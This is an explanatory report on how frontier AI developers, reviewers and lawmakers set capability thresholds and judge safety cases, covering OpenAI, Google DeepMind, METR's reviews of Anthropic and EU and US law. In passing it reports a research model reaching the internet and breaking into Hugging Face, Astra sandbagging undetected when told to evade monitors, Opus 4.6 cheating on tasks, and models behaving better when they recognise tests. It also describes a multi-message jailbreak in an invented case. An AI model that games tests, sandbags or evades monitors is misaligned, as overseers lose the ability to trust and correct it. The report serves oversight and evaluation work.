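4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
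5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The individual veto is a significant change from the Preparedness Framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. Individual vetoes would also block more good runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, about 27% would be blocked, compared with about 3% under majority voting.

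The reviewers won't be fully independent, because the head of research and the chief scientist both have reasons to want the run to continue. OpenAI's answer is to hold the leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so they can undo its effects.

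These guidelines would address several failures in the Hugging Face incident, in which staff saw warnings but nobody stopped the tests. However, they don't pair risk indicators with mitigation thresholds. The requirement applies to all frontier reinforcement learning, whatever a model's capabilities, and the guidelines let reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable. Without a level set in advance, two leaders could read the same dissent report, agree on its risk estimate and still disagree about whether to use their vetoes.

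OpenAI said it was already applying the guidelines and was developing a framework to codify them. Its November document on managing risk described its current practice instead of setting new capability thresholds. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. Training runs had no internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

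The 35-second standard is measurable, as a mitigation threshold needs to be, but it covers only the last step. The targets OpenAI set in August allow up to 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff after the monitors detect something, and another 30 minutes for staff to investigate. The automatic stop matters more in an emergency because it doesn't have to wait for staff.

OpenAI has also begun to argue for thresholds that all developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models passed an agreed limit. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the limit or how a developer would pass the check.

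### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. Karnofsky criticised the first version of the framework, from May 2024, for not matching mitigations to levels. In February 2025, the company added a recommended level of security for each capability level. It addressed these recommendations to the whole field, arguing that one company's security does much less good if others don't follow. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later.

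The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a response plan goes to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

Under the third version of its framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind conducts a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For the levels that concern AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal deployment, because a model that speeds up research could be dangerous even if it is never released. Google DeepMind ties safety cases to its capability thresholds more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a similar argument but doesn't promise to make one itself in every case, and OpenAI's guidelines require one whether or not a model has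 crossed a threshold. But Google DeepMind has not published a number for acceptable risk, so its reviewers must decide without one whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, largely adapted from Campos and colleagues' method, and gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

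They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that adopted the best existing practices would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes linking risk indicators to control indicators. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they have few good examples of these pairings to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and a company without one can't show that meeting a mitigation threshold keeps the risk acceptable.

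The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or promised to develop mitigations later. Violations of such commitments are harder to detect than violations of a numerical threshold, so the frameworks with the fewest apparent violations aren't necessarily the ones that companies follow best.

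The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria. The team, which included Campos, scored companies against a standard that some of its own members had designed, and a different team might have given more credit for flexibility. The researchers also scored what companies had written, not what they did, so Anthropic's score would not have risen for its decision to apply ASL-3 on uncertain evidence or fallen for the missing filters on its contractors' chats.

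At least two of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0 of its framework, and a new assessment might raise its marks for outside review and lower them for the pause and for security against states. OpenAI has added the Frontier Governance Framework and its training guidelines, which would probably raise its score for governance more than its score for pairing risk indicators with mitigation thresholds.

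## How do reviewers judge whether a safety case holds?

A developer has a stake in its own safety case, so the case is more convincing if someone without that stake has tried to refute it. Reviewers do this mainly by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

### Reviewing an invented case

Suppose the company in the earlier examples submits a safeguards argument for its chatbot. It still tolerates a 1% chance per year of an attack that does $500 million of damage. Its red team needed six hours to get each harmful answer past the safeguards, so the company expects only two of the 20 criminal groups to persist and puts the yearly risk at about 0.4%.

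The reviewer starts with the top claim, "The chatbot's safeguards withstand all known jailbreaks." This could be true even if the risk were well over 1%, because criminals can invent new jailbreaks. The reviewer sends the claim back, and the company rewrites it to cover the same harm, probability and period as the tolerance.

Next, the reviewer traces each supporting claim to its evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What the reviewer finds |
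|---|---|---|
| About 20 groups would try each year | Incident records and an expert survey | The estimate is rough, but the company chose a figure near the top of the range |
| An attack requires about 40 harmful answers | A trial by the company's security staff | Criminals with less skill would probably need more answers, so the figure is cautious |
| Each answer takes six hours of work | The red team's report | The red team attacked a different filter from the one in use |
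| The company would fix a new jailbreak within a month | Records of past fixes | The slowest fix took 20 days |

The reviewer found the problem with the filter by comparing the version number in the red team's report with the settings of the live product. The red team had attacked a filter that reads whole conversations. The company had since switched to a cheaper one that reads each message separately, so users could get past it by spreading a harmful request over several messages.

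*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, which distinguishes unsupported claims from false ones. The discovery about the filter makes the six-hour claim unsupported, because the new filter might be just as good but nobody has shown that it is. Every claim that depends on this one, including the top claim, is also unsupported, however good the rest of the evidence is.

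To check the claim, the reviewer repeats the test on the live product and gets each answer in one hour. At one hour per answer, 12 groups would continue and the yearly risk would be about 2.4%. The company now has to restore the old filter, improve the new one or restrict access, and then test again.

A reviewer can't repeat every test, so it makes sense to repeat those that could change the verdict. If there were twice as many criminal groups as the company estimated, the risk would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is still within the tolerance. An error in the hours per answer could weaken the argument much more.

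Finally, the reviewer asks what result would have led the company to delay the release. "Less than three hours per answer" is a good reply, because the risk reaches 1% at three hours. If the company can't name any such result, the test could never have counted against the release and so does little to support it. METR made a similar complaint about the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), writing that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals.

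### Who should look for defeaters?

Barrett and colleagues don't expect the writers of a safety case to be impartial, and compare them to defence lawyers, who argue as strongly as they can for one side while a prosecutor argues for the other. In their procedure, the writers first criticise their own work, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't help write the case then look for further defeaters, as the author of a dissent report does under OpenAI's training guidelines. Finally, outsiders review the case. The writers revise it after each stage and record any doubts they can't resolve.

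The checklist for reviewers includes errors of logic as well as gaps in the evidence. A word such as "uplift" might have a stricter meaning in the top claim than in the claims beneath it. The designers of a test might have assumed that models lack the ability it is meant to measure. Or the company might have chosen an unusually hard proxy task, which a dangerous model could fail.

Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system as evidence that outsiders help. The review uncovered a risk of accidental launch, and someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

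Safety case reviewers usually see only what the developer chooses to share, whereas prosecutors can compel people to hand over evidence. The developer also decides whether to release the model, unlike in a trial, where a judge or jury decides the verdict.

### How confident does a reviewer need to be?

Most claims in a safety case are uncertain, and small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on three independent claims and the reviewer is 90% confident in each, the chance that all three are true is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

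Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident a reviewer could be in one claim from Goemans and colleagues' hacking template, that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five, and they then have one day to shut the model down. Each of these three steps needs evidence and a reason to trust that evidence, which makes six parts, and the claim that connects the steps is the seventh. When Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% to each part, confidence in the whole was about 17%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to be about 99.3% confident in every part. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

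Multiplying is correct only if the claims are independent, and here they aren't. The same people and budget might support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. A good team makes all three more likely to work, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With three claims at 90%, the chance that all are true could be as high as 90%. It can't be lower than 70%, because the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the three 10% doubts. Assurance 2.0 offers this minimum as a cautious alternative to multiplying. In the seven-part example, the doubts add up to 150%, so the minimum is zero.

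A shared cause of failure weakens a safety case when its claims are meant to back each other up, because the claims can all fail together. The same jailbreaks can get past several filters, and several tests can mislead reviewers if the model recognises them as tests.

The reviewer's estimates can also all be wrong for the same reason. If all three 90% figures came from the same overoptimistic team and each should have been 60%, the chance that all three claims are true would be 22%, not 73%.

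Multiplying confidence levels also penalises careful work. If a writer divides one vague claim into five precise ones, the reviewer has five confidence levels to multiply instead of one, so the result can fall even though the argument has improved. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the result upwards to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

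It is also unclear where the numbers should come from. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model act as experts in a Delphi survey and estimate how likely eight defeaters of the hacking template were to hold. The copies put the chance that serious attacks would remain undisclosed at 69%, and the chance that developers would have an incentive not to shut a model down at 67%. Only one defeater, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was rated below 60%, at 19%. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the survey. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and simulated experts differed widely from human experts in SaferAI's ransomware study.

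The confidence a reviewer needs depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. In the invented case as the company first wrote it, the yearly risk is 0.4% if the argument is right. Suppose it is 4%, the risk without any safeguards, if the argument is wrong. A reviewer who is 95% confident in the argument should then estimate the risk at about 0.6%, which is within the 1% tolerance:

*95% × 0.4% + 5% × 4% ≈ 0.6%*

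If the reviewer is 73% confident in the argument, the estimated risk is about 1.4%, which is too high. The company needs the reviewer to be at least 83% confident. If a wrong argument meant a 50% yearly chance of catastrophe, the reviewer would need to be almost 99% confident.

Rough numbers are more reliable for deciding what to investigate first. In Barrett and colleagues' seven-part example, refuting the defeater that past attacks of a new type had gone undetected for weeks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Refuting the defeater that managers under pressure had ignored the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20% and take more effort, so the developer should investigate the undetected attacks first. But it should deal with any defeater that threatens the argument's logic before either of these, because better evidence can't fix an invalid argument.

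### Criticisms of the method

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will mostly find reasons to think it is. She recommends that they look instead for ways it could cause an accident.

The Nimrod aircraft is the standard example of "paper safety." Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years.

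Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers already regard as a badly made one.

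That reply is right about the ideal, but the Nimrod case shows that a large organisation with experience of safety cases can still produce a bad one. A better answer to both Leveson and Greenblatt is that developers will be biased whatever kind of document they write, but a safety case at least states which claims its conclusion depends on, so critics know what to check. This helps only if critics have the access and time to do so and the developer has to respond.

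Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan are sceptical, partly because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But AI developers could still give somebody the job of arguing against the safety case without requiring a risk case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that most AI safety cases begin too late. Engineers make aircraft engines safe through careful decisions throughout the design, as well as final tests. AI safety cases, by contrast, tend to rely on a failure to find serious problems in the finished model. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept this. They also found gaps in the arguments. In Goemans and colleagues' hacking template, for example, the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack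 rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

They add that researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers use the term without adopting the methods, that experience is little evidence that safety cases will work for AI.

AI developers have a partial defence, because nobody can yet explain a language model's behaviour in the detail with which an engineer can usually explain why each part of an engine is strong enough. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests, but this doesn't excuse them from recording their decisions. A reviewer could ask what dangerous material the company removed from the training data, what warnings its staff raised during training, and what the company changed in response. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed for training runs would address some of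 this criticism.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence of how review works in practice comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

METR reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after reading Anthropic's unredacted report and asking more than two dozen questions. It rated 15 claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven, but rejected none.

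The main dispute was whether Anthropic's tests would have revealed a misaligned model. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests. METR was uncertain, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR (2026) also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. On one of METR's sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs.

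In response to METR's comments on the 11 February version, Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had traced the risk of misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, when it could also arise at other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR still thought the report contained too few predictions that a test could prove wrong, and it still had significant doubts about the tests for hidden goals.

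METR was more critical two months later in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that there was little risk because Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Three thought the model could probably do the job within three months with modest improvements to its tools, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, but not the employees whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but worried that people might feel pressed to give a reassuring answer. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted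 a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) called this a significant problem in its original review, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

The wording of the survey was a bigger weakness. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Employees were also told in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

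METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

This was a reasonable way to judge the model, because so many users would very likely have noticed such an ability. But a reviewer can't use that evidence before a model's release, when a safety case matters most. Months without an incident are also much weaker evidence about hidden goals than about research ability, because a model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do serious damage.

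Timing was also a problem with a later review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". It came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's assessment applied. By then Anthropic had already decided how to use the models the report covered, though a review that late can still improve the next one.

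Anthropic had the right to veto the reviews that METR published in March, May and October 2026. It vetoed none of them, though METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about Anthropic's training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was conducting the March and May reviews, so outsiders would probably have noticed if either had not appeared.

### Evaluators inside the companies

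A reviewer who sees only a finished document or model can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

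Anthropic and OpenAI both began versions of this in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire develop tools for understanding how models behave.

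| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools | Each organisation works on site within an agreed scope |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially | Assessors disclose conflicts of interest and observe "cool off" periods |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

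The biggest difference is in access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI in which six Apollo staff will examine whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.

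OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar conclusion, but praises the choice of assessors and welcomes a programme that OpenAI set up voluntarily.

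A narrow scope makes it easier to miss problems that lie between one team's work and another's. In the invented case, an assessor who could read the red team's report but not the settings of the live product would have found nothing wrong. An assessor could also have missed the hacking tests that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover, or the contractors' chats where Anthropic's filters didn't run. But six people with broad access can't examine everything at a large company, and a clear assignment may help them finish something useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access.

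Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This partly makes up for the narrow scope of that work, because readers will be able to distinguish problems Apollo looked for and didn't find from problems it had no chance to look for.

A month before METR's team started at Anthropic, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to be a real check on it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR. Anthropic's policy for external reviews of its Risk Reports excludes reviewers with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but doesn't mention friendships or shared offices.

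METR's criticism of the employee survey shows that these ties haven't kept it from publishing findings that embarrass Anthropic. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners are backed by the state. METR's only power is to publish what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

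### What outsiders still can't check

Anthropic marked five redactions in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR read the missing passages and concluded that publishing them would do the company some harm and bring the public little benefit. By that measure, Anthropic was open. But the section on automated research that METR reviewed in May had no marked redactions, even though it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring data and the employee survey. Without such marks, readers may never know that the company left evidence out.

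Some disagreements depend on information that only one or two organisations have. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor that it was unlikely to behave much worse. After learning privately how the training had changed, METR thought the differences might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer much assurance. Outsiders can't decide who is right because they can't examine the changes.

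Anthropic's private answers also led METR to drop or soften some of its objections, and readers have to trust that those answers were good. In one case, Anthropic told METR that a test of Opus 4.6's ability to carry out secret tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability itself, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

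Even with employee-like access, METR can't show the public all the evidence it sees. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine that evidence. Other experts, who might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, couldn't examine it.

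Anthropic has promised to commission a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The reviewer would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. However, Anthropic's leaders, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are serious enough to require a review. It is also unclear whether the promise applies yet, since Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of models it had not yet built. The trust can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

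## What do laws and governments require?

METR can criticise a company's risk report, but only a government can force the company to write one or stop it from releasing the model. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover the most capable AI models. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements.

The laws in Europe, California and New York all let developers choose their own capability thresholds. None requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas the operator of an oil platform in British waters must get approval before running the platform. The laws differ most in what developers must show. In Europe, developers must justify their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable. In California and New York, they must publish a framework and follow it, whether or not it keeps the risk low.

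The table compares these rules with the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company define thresholds? | Yes, as measurable risk tiers | Yes, in a form it chooses | Yes, much as in California | No |
| Must it tie mitigations to them? | Yes, at a high level for each tier | It must explain how test results lead to mitigations | Much as in California | No |
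| When does the duty begin? | When the company knows a model will pass a computing limit | When it starts training a model above a computing limit | Much as in California, from January 2027 | During training |
| Who reviews the argument? | Usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office if it chooses | Nobody has to | A new state office oversees developers but doesn't approve models | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
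| What happens if it fails? | The company must not proceed, and the Commission can fine it or order a recall | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing specified |

### Europe: justifying the risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

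Capability thresholds appear in the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice, not in the EU AI Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

A company that signs must define risk tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, which makes them capability thresholds. At least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also describe, at a high level, the mitigations each tier would require, so it has to pair at least one threshold with mitigations before the model reaches that threshold.

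The company in the earlier examples could set a tier at the hacking score at which criminals have a 0.2% chance of success per attack, and require safeguards that block 75% of attacks. Or it could just require "enhanced safeguards" at that tier. The Code requires only a high-level description, so both versions might be acceptable, but a reviewer could check only the first.

The company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. It can give a range or a probability distribution, but must state its assumptions. For the company in the earlier example, with its 40-hour threshold, a good forecast would give both possible dates, about 7 and 14 months away, and explain that they depend on how fast time horizons grow. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could later check which was right.

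Of all the duties in these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a company to plan its protections before training. A company that expects to pass a tier in 7 months, and knows that its security upgrade takes 12, would have documented that it expects to reach the tier before the upgrade is finished.

Before the company offers a model in Europe, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. But the company doesn't have to submit the report until the model goes on the market, or in some circumstances up to 15 business days later, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read it.

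The Code forbids a company to continue developing, offering or using a model unless the company has found the risks acceptable. This is the closest thing in current law to a duty to prove safety. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself. One might tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and another 5%, and both could comply with the Code if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $300 million. If each month of delay cost $50 million, as in the earlier example, waiting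 seven months for better security would cost $350 million, so the company might save money by releasing the model and paying the fine. It probably wouldn't if the Commission also ordered it to withdraw the model.

The act mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not cover a research model that its developer never intended to release, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

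### California and New York: following a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they apply mitigations based on their test results, and how they review the results and mitigations before they release a model or use it extensively themselves.

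The computing-power threshold is easy to check but measures danger poorly. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of such an incident but gives no probability, so it doesn't set a complete risk tolerance. The $500 million cyberattack in the worked example would be too small to count. Thousands of separate $1 million thefts wouldn't count either, even though they would total more than $1 billion.

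Suppose a company's framework requires level 3 security for any model that scores at least 60% on a hacking test. Its new model scores 64%, and the company has level 3 security, so it can release the model. The company doesn't have to show that level 3 security keeps the risk from such a model below any limit, so it has followed its framework even if most experts think level 3 is far too weak.

If the company had only level 2 security, releasing the model would break the law. This makes the law stronger than a voluntary framework, which a company can ignore without being fined. But the company could raise its threshold to 70% before releasing the model. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the company could release the model before explaining the change.

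The duty also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises level 3 security when a model scores 60% has a more useful framework than one that promises to "consider stronger measures", but it takes more legal risk because its promise is much easier to break.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines. If a delay costs $50 million per month, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than the cost of one day's delay. Some of the law's other provisions may affect companies more. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if someone's life is in immediate danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or punish employees who report such risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers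 some models that the public never sees.

A case under this law might resemble The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had done what its own document promised, but not whether Astra was safe.

New York nearly went further and imposed a duty about safety itself. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

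The original ban would have required more of developers, but a court would have found it harder to apply. Without an agreed risk tolerance, a judge would have had to decide whether, say, a 0.4% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack was unreasonable.

### How OpenAI turned these duties into a framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the European Code. The framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a definition it takes largely from California's law. Its risk tiers and safety margins come from the European Code.

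For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. To reach Tier 2 for biology, a model must give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline stops a company from arguing that its model adds little because rival models are already just as helpful.

The tiers for loss of control are newer, and OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory. At Tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to. At Tier 2, it can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is escaping human control.

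These definitions create a measurement problem because the company can't fully trust the test results of a model that belongs in Tier 2 or 3. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. This ability meets at least part of the Tier 2 description, so readers have good reason to ask which tier OpenAI gave Astra.

OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as having reached it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Both rules are cautious, but neither sets the size of the safety margin, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would act on a model that scored 10 points below a threshold or only on one that scored 2 points below.

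If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why and what could make that justification fail. For its most capable models, the company considers every six months whether the Model Report needs an update. It can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

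The public document leaves out two of the most useful things the Code requires: which mitigations go with which tier, and when OpenAI expects to reach the next tier. Both may be in the full version, since the Code lets companies publish only a summary. In that case, only the AI Office could check the pairings. OpenAI has made little progress with tiers for harmful manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, because the danger comes mostly from how people use a model, for example to run an influence campaign.

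The framework covers models that OpenAI has released. It also covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight.

### Voluntary agreements in Washington

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a way for the government to examine frontier models before release. The largest AI companies agreed to the resulting process at a White House meeting in August. According to Nolan (2026), a company can hand over a model for up to 30 days, and officials from across the administration will examine it (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The review reportedly covers only models whose weights are private, which excludes the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

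The government asked for models as close to launch as possible, which is when the commercial pressure to find them safe is greatest.

The administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds, and the June order allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models it covers. Some secrecy may be justified, because a published test of weapons skills could help attackers, and companies could train their models to pass it or to stay just below it. But a developer can't begin a 12-month security upgrade for a threshold it doesn't know about. The few companies at the briefing may know more than their smaller competitors. Nolan reports that these competitors worry customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models.

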